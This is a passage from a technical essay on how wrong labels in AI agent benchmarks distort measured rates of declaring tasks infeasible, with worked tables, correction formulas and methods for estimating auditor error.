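Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks with each label, ε = 10% and δ = 5%. An agent with *a* = 5% and *u* = 25% would produce these results.

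| Label | True state | Tasks | Agent declares infeasible | Agent does not declare infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Feasible | 360 | 18 | 342 |
| Feasible | Infeasible | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Infeasible | Infeasible | 380 | 285 | 95 |
| Infeasible | Feasible | 20 | 1 | 19 |

The evaluator sees only the labels and so counts 18 + 30 = 48 over-declarations in 400 tasks, or 12%. Thirty of those 48 were correct decisions. The under-declarations come to 95 + 19 = 114 in 400, or 28.5%. In general:

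measured over-declaration = (1 − ε)*a* + ε(1 − *u*)

measured under-declaration = (1 − δ)*u* + δ(1 − *a*)

The statistics paper *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) uses the same formulas for any classifier whose test data have wrong labels. Its own case is distinguishing neutrons from gamma rays in a detector, where physicists cannot get a pure sample of either. Both formulas assume that an agent treats a mislabelled task like any other task of its true kind, which is often false.

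Wrong labels raise measured over-declaration by ε(1 − *a* − *u*) and measured under-declaration by δ(1 − *a* − *u*) above their true values. The error is therefore largest for the best agents, as these examples with the same ε and δ show.

| Agent | True over-declaration | True under-declaration | Measured over-declaration | Measured under-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
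| Good | 5% | 25% | 12% | 28.5% |
| Poor | 20% | 60% | 22% | 61% |
| Declares half of all tasks infeasible at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never declares a task infeasible | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Under these formulas, a perfect agent has a measured over-declaration rate of exactly ε and a measured under-declaration rate of exactly δ. An agent can only get a measured over-declaration rate below ε by failing to declare some of the infeasible tasks infeasible.

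### How the better agent can rank second

Wrong labels can reverse a comparison because they raise the measured error rates of good agents more. In the next table, agent B has lower true over- and under-declaration rates than agent A, but a higher measured over-declaration rate when ε is 10%.

| | True over-declaration | True under-declaration | Measured over-declaration | Measured under-declaration (δ = 5%) |
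|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8% | 60% | 11.2% | 61.6% |
| Agent B | 4% | 10% | 12.6% | 14.3% |

Agent A wrongly gives up on twice as many feasible tasks as agent B, which adds 3.6 points to A's measured over-declaration rate relative to B's. But A recognises only 40% of the impossible tasks mislabelled as feasible, while B recognises 90%, which adds 5 points to B's rate relative to A's. B's measured rate is therefore 1.4 points higher, even though A over-declares more often.

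The order of the agents reverses when ε times the gap in under-declaration exceeds (1 − ε) times the gap in over-declaration. Here the gaps are 50 and 4 points, so any ε above 7.4% reverses the order. If the agents were equally good at recognising infeasible tasks, no ε below 100% would reverse it.

A task that every agent fails does not change how agents rank on an ordinary success rate. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on 3,076 medical exam questions and found 107 that all of them missed. Those questions lower every model's score equally. They could change the ranking if the benchmark measured over-declaration, because models that correctly reported a problem with a question would be penalised.

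Publishing both rates limits the damage. As long as ε and δ add up to less than 100%, a better agent cannot look worse on both measured rates. Adding the two rates also preserves the order, because

1 − (measured over + measured under) = (1 − ε − δ)(1 − *a* − *u*)

The sum is 72.8% for agent A and 26.9% for agent B, so B does better. But an evaluator who cares much more about one kind of error than the other needs the corrected rates, not just the sum.

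There is mixed evidence from image classification on how often wrong labels change model rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that smaller models tended to overtake larger ones on ImageNet photographs whose labels could be corrected. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports much less movement on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. Correcting the labels of its ImageNet images moved the ten best models by at most two places, although 32% of the images had no correct label. Both studies measured accuracy, which does not penalize a model for noticing a bad label, so declaration rates may be less stable.

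### Why a small set of infeasible tasks has worse labels

Epsilon and delta are shares of the tasks with a given label, so they can differ from the rate at which builders mislabel tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 900 feasible and 100 infeasible tasks, and the builders mislabel 5% of each. They label 855 feasible tasks and 5 infeasible ones as feasible, so ε is 0.6%. But they label 95 infeasible tasks and 45 feasible ones as infeasible, so δ is 32%. The agent with a true under-declaration rate of 25% would then have a measured rate of 47.5%.

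Blanchard and colleagues distinguish these two descriptions of label error and note that Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Web and desktop benchmarks are exposed to this problem because few of their tasks are infeasible (30 of 369 in OSWorld, for example).

With so few tasks, it is also hard to separate the effects of chance from those of labelling errors. *CURA* (2026) describes a check that runs before a computer-use agent starts and refuses tasks it judges infeasible. It refused 20 of the 27 tasks labelled infeasible and missed seven, an under-declaration rate of 26%. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 45%. If three of the seven missed tasks were actually feasible, the rate would be 17%, which is within that interval.

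The check refused none of the 333 tasks labelled feasible, which suggests that few of them are mislabelled in a way it would normally notice. If it recognises about three-quarters of infeasible tasks, at most about 1.2% of the 333 can be mislabelled in this way, at 95% confidence.

### Why hard subsets are worse

Evaluators often build harder benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that agents fail. Mislabelled tasks pass this filter more often than sound ones because agents almost always fail them.

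Suppose 5% of the tasks labelled feasible are infeasible and always failed, and an agent fails 20% of the correctly labelled ones. It then fails 5% + (95% × 20%) = 24% of all the tasks. Mislabelled tasks make up 5/24, or 21%, of its failures, about four times their share of the full set. Now suppose a hard subset is built from those failures. An agent with a true over-declaration rate (*a*) of 5% and a true under-declaration rate (*u*) of 25% would have a measured over-declaration rate of 8.5% on the full set and about 20% on the hard subset, even if it behaved the same way on both.

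Guo writes the same calculation as

θ = π*c*/*f*

where π is the share of wrong labels in the full set, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive the filter, *f* is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the example, π is 5%, *c* is 100% and *f* is 24%.

Guo measured the effect of wrong labels using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled from scratch. According to the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, 28% had a wrong label. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% did. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a builder of a hard benchmark would want.

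The medical questions show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%). This is one model's opinion, but in 94 of the 107 cases at least eight models gave the same alternative answer, which also suggests that the key is at fault.

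No classifier out of 66 matched the label on about a fifth of ImageNet's wrongly labelled images. On the rest, at least one gave the wrong answer that the label required. Agents may differ because they can pass an infeasible task only through something like a faulty checker, so *c* should be closer to 100% and the enrichment stronger.

Requiring several agents to fail makes the filter stricter, but it is hard to predict by how much. If three agents each failed 20% of sound tasks independently, 87% of the tasks that all three failed would be mislabelled. But agents tend to fail the same sound tasks. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. On the first attempt, all ten failed the same 45 or so chains (16%). If their failures had been independent, fewer than one such chain would be expected. Some of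 those chains may be faulty, but many are probably just hard.

Checking the tasks left after filtering can remove the problem. ImageNet-A is another set of images that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected the clear pictures. Guo had one annotator label a sample of the released set, and 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

### Faults that an agent cannot see

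The formula for over-declaration assumes that an agent recognises a mislabelled task as infeasible at its usual rate, 1 − *u*. This is reasonable when a tool is missing, because the agent can read the list of tools, but not when the only fault is in a hidden test, because the agent never sees the test or its result.

Coding agents usually stop when their own tests pass. Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished implementations were correct, and the models were right only 53% of the time. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features in stages, reports that only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

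These results concern real mistakes by agents on tasks assumed to be sound, but they suggest that agents will also submit failing fixes when the hidden test is at fault. An agent that writes a reasonable fix and sees its own tests pass has no reason to declare the task impossible.

For such a task, the chance of a declaration is therefore about *a*, as on a feasible task, instead of 1 − *u*. If *v* is the share of tasks labelled feasible that have a *visible* obstacle, the formula becomes

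measured over-declaration = (1 − *v*)*a* + *v*(1 − *u*)

Hidden faults drop out. They still lower the success rate, but they don't inflate over-declaration.

The difference is large on SWE-bench Verified. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. About 49 had tests that were too strict, and 26 had tests for work that the description never mentioned. The agent cannot see either kind of test, so at most the remaining 7 tasks, or 1.4% of the benchmark, are likely to have an obvious obstacle. The agent with *a* = 5% and *u* = 25% would have a measured over-declaration rate of 16.5% if the faults in all 82 tasks were visible, and 6.0% if only those in the 7 were.

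In some tasks, the fault is partly visible if the evaluator counts a request for clarification as a declaration, as Liu and colleagues do. The user in scikit-learn-14520, for example, asks whether a behaviour is a bug, so a careful agent could see that the request is unclear, even though it cannot see which warning the test expects.

The share of faults visible to the agent can also be larger than an audit of the tests suggests, because an incompatible package or a blocked network connection shows up as soon as the agent runs the code. The scoring penalises an agent for reporting such a fault but not for ignoring it and submitting anyway.

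### Solving for the true rates

With estimates of ε and δ, the evaluator can work backwards from the measured rates. Write *O* for measured over-declaration and *U* for measured under-declaration. Rearranging the two formulas gives

*O* − ε = (1 − ε)*a* − ε*u*

*U* − δ = (1 − δ)*u* − δ*a*

Multiplying the first line by (1 − δ) and the second by ε, then adding them, eliminates *u*. What is left on the right is *a* multiplied by (1 − ε)(1 − δ) − εδ, which equals 1 − ε − δ. The same method eliminates *a* from the other equation, so

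*a* = [(1 − δ)*O* − ε(1 − *U*)] / (1 − ε − δ)

*u* = [(1 − ε)*U* − δ(1 − *O*)] / (1 − ε − δ)

The measured rates of 12% and 28.5% give numerators of 0.0425 and 0.2125. Dividing each by 0.85 recovers the true rates of 5% and 25%.

The correction is impossible if ε and δ add up to 100%, because the divisor is then zero and the labels carry no information. Blanchard and colleagues require the sum to be below 100%, which means roughly that most labels are right. As the sum approaches 100%, the divisor shrinks and magnifies every error in the inputs.

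A correction that uses ε where it should use *v* can give badly wrong results. Suppose the 10% of tasks that are faulty all have hidden faults. The agent with a true over-declaration rate of 5% then has a measured rate of 5%, which the correction changes to −2.8%. A negative rate is impossible, so the evaluator can tell that something is wrong. An agent with a true rate of 10% has a measured rate of 10%, which the correction changes to 2.7%. That result looks plausible, although the uncorrected figure was right.

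### GPT-5.5 on FeasiGen

FeasiGen is a good case for the correction because the obstacle is a missing tool and the human check puts δ at about 5.3%. GPT-5.5 continued on 21.5% of all the tasks labelled infeasible. Cheng and colleagues do not report a separate over-declaration rate, so *a* has to be assumed. At 5%, the formula for under-declaration can be solved on its own:

*u* = [*U* − δ(1 − *a*)] / (1 − δ) = (0.215 − 0.053 × 0.95) / 0.947 = 17.4%

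*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) derives a correction of the same form for data where only one kind of label is unreliable.

The assumed value of *a* has little effect on the corrected rate, which is 17.1% if GPT-5.5 never over-declares and 18.2% if it does so on a fifth of feasible tasks. The estimate of δ has a larger effect. The corrected rate is 19.1% at the low end of δ's interval (3.2%) and 14.6% at the high end (8.6%). If the 1,036 tasks are also treated as a sample of all the tasks the pipeline could produce, the combined 95% interval is about 14% to 21%.

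The same correction has a smaller effect on weaker models.

| Model | Measured under-declaration | Corrected (δ = 5.3%, *a* = 5%) | Share of recorded errors expected on mislabelled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 17.4% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 21.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 63.8% | 8% |

The last column shows the hard-subset effect again. Although only about one label in twenty is wrong, nearly a quarter of GPT-5.5's recorded errors would be on tasks that were feasible. A researcher who read only the recorded errors to learn why the model continues would partly be studying correct behaviour.

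The ranking of GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B holds in this case, because their true under-declaration rates would be equal only if GPT-5.5 over-declared about 73 percentage points more often.

The correction also assumes that GPT-5.5 continues on 95% of the mislabelled tasks, as it does on other feasible ones. It may continue on fewer, because the most obvious tool for these tasks has been removed and the prompt forbids workarounds with unrelated tools. If it continued on them only as often as on the infeasible tasks, the measured 21.5% would need no correction. The true rate is therefore probably between 17% and 21.5%, ignoring sampling error.

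### What a small audit can support

Most benchmarks have no estimate of ε from a random sample, so an evaluator who wants to correct for it has to audit some tasks. The next table shows the result when the audit finds 10% of sampled tasks infeasible, the measured rates are 12% and 28.5%, and δ is known to be 5%.

| Tasks audited | Found infeasible | 95% interval for ε | Corrected over-declaration rate |
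|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 9.2% down to below zero |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 7.6% down to 0.9% |
| 500 | 50 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 6.8% down to 2.7% |

An audit of 50 tasks is too small to show whether the agent wrongly gives up on one feasible task in eleven or on none. The measured rates still rule out part of the interval, because any ε above 15.9% would make the corrected rate negative.

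The sample used to estimate *v* also has to be random, so the 59.4% from OpenAI's audit of often-failed tasks can't be used. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken covers the whole benchmark, but it can't be used either because it counts hidden and visible faults together.

Reviewing the decisions that counted against the agent is a more direct check and takes less work. In the first example, the evaluator would review the 48 tasks labelled feasible that the agent declared infeasible, and find that 30 really were infeasible and 18 were not. The true over-declaration rate is 18 divided by the number of feasible tasks. The evaluator would count 370 feasible tasks after removing those 30, which gives a rate of 4.9%, or 360 if they also knew about the 10 infeasible tasks that the agent missed, which gives 5.0%.

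This method doesn't require assumptions about how agents treat mislabelled tasks, and it automatically excludes hidden faults. For GPT-5.5 on FeasiGen, evaluators would review the 223 tasks on which the model continued, fewer than the 283 that the annotators checked. But evaluators have to repeat the review for every agent. Reviewers who know that the agent objected to a task may be too ready to agree, so the evaluator should mix in tasks that the agent accepted.

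### Auditors who make mistakes

So far the audits have been perfect, but reviewers miss faulty tasks and flag sound ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, published in 1978. Applied to an audit, it is

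true share infeasible = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of infeasible tasks that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate, or one minus the specificity, is the share of feasible tasks that the reviewer flags.

If 10% of tasks are infeasible, a reviewer who catches 60% of infeasible tasks and wrongly flags 15% of feasible ones, the rates from the earlier example about OpenAI's 2024 review, flags 19.5% of all tasks. Using that figure as ε would nearly double the true value and give a negative over-declaration rate for the agent in the first example. Correcting for the reviewer's errors gives (0.195 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15), which is 10%.

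The estimated share of infeasible tasks depends heavily on the reviewer's false alarm rate. If the true rate were 18% instead of 15%, the same flags would imply that 3.6% of tasks are infeasible. At 10%, they would imply 19%.

Edwards and colleagues show how uncertain a corrected estimate can be, using an HIV survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false alarm rate, which a separate study had measured on only 32 uninfected people. The confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed is also known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. As an alternative, Edwards and colleagues describe resampling the main study and the validation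 data together many times to see how much the estimate varies.

AI researchers have begun to use the same approach. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The researchers checked the model on 164 labelled pairs, where it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They then used these error rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates stayed the same.

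Error rates measured on some datasets may not hold on another. Guo used two language models to look for wrong labels and measured their error rates on four sets of ImageNet images. They caught between 40% and 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the set. Correcting for these error rates on ImageNet-A implied that at most 3% of its labels were wrong. A human annotator found that 10% were wrong, and the two models had jointly caught only one of those errors.

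The human annotator's error rates were uncertain too. On ImageNet-Hard images from other sources, the annotator found 41% of labels wrong. In a test on images whose true labels were known, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels, which raises the estimate to 57%. With only 14 test cases, the interval runs from 40% to 90%. An evaluator who calibrates reviewers on a few deliberately broken tasks would face the same uncertainty, and might also overestimate the catch rate if the planted faults are more obvious than real ones.

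### Estimating errors without known answers

Evaluators can estimate error rates without a set of tasks whose true state is known if several independent methods have judged the same tasks. Hui and Walter worked out when this is possible for medical tests. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain Hui and Walter's reasoning by counting unknowns.

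If three reviewers each judge every task in a benchmark as feasible or infeasible, there are eight possible patterns of answers. The total number of tasks is fixed, so only seven of the eight pattern counts are independent. These are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the share of infeasible tasks and each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate.

| Design | Independent counts | Unknowns | Enough data? |
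|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one benchmark | 1 | 3 | No |
| Two reviewers, one benchmark | 3 | 5 | No |
| Three reviewers, one benchmark | 7 | 7 | Just enough |
| Two reviewers, two benchmarks with different shares of infeasible tasks | 6 | 6 | Just enough |

FeasiGen's check seems to qualify for this method because two annotators judged samples from four benchmarks, which gives 12 counts for 8 unknowns. But Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method performs very poorly when the groups have similar shares, and the confirmed shares in the four benchmarks were all between 93.3% and 96.0%.

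A related method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, also estimates the probable true answer for each item. It starts from something like a majority vote, uses those provisional answers to estimate each reviewer's error rates, then recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable reviewers. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

In their basic form, both methods assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent once the true state of the task is fixed. When reviewers read the same documents, their mistakes are often correlated. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 tasks were flawed, and no reviewer could see the flaw in 60 of them. Either method would treat those 60 as sound, because all the reviewers agree that they are, and would estimate the flawed share at about 24% instead of 30%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would reduce the random error in the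 estimate but would not correct this bias.

Lewis and Torgerson describe models that allow for shared mistakes, but each additional term needs more data. They recommend assuming that tests make mistakes independently only when the tests are based on different biology. For agent tasks, the equivalent would be to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as reading the task, attempting it without seeing the tests, and running varied correct solutions through the checker.

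### A third label

All these corrections assume that every task is eventually classed as feasible or infeasible, but some cases remain unresolved. FeasiGen's annotators rejected 5 labels without recording a clear reason, and Guo's annotator marked 60 of 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear. Guo reports that the share of wrong labels is 7% if all 60 unclear labels are right and 37% if all are wrong.

Benchmark builders could do the same by labeling such tasks "unresolved". Suppose reviewers find that 850 of 1,000 tasks are feasible, 50 are infeasible and 100 are unresolved. An agent declares 34 of the feasible tasks and 30 of the unresolved ones infeasible. Its over-declaration rate is 4.0% without the unresolved tasks. With them, the rate could be as low as 3.7% (34 out of 920) if the agent was right about every unresolved task, or as high as 7.3% (64 out of 880) if it was wrong about every one.

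These bounds hold regardless of why the tasks are unresolved. If two agents' bounds don't overlap, their ranking doesn't depend on the unresolved tasks. If they do overlap, resolving some of the 100 tasks would probably do more to settle the ranking than running the agents again.

Dropping the unresolved tasks would be easier, but it would probably remove many hard feasible ones, as would keeping only the tasks that people solved. Calling them feasible by default risks counting impossible tasks as feasible. When Cuadron and Gupta built their benchmark, two models attempted every request and between them solved 78% of the released ones. The builders checked the rest for behaviour that the tests demanded but the text omitted, then rewrote those requests or kept them as "hard but fair". The original developers' code passes the tests for all of them, so the tests can be satisfied, but neither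 model solved the remaining 22%, so the trial doesn't show that their text is sufficient.
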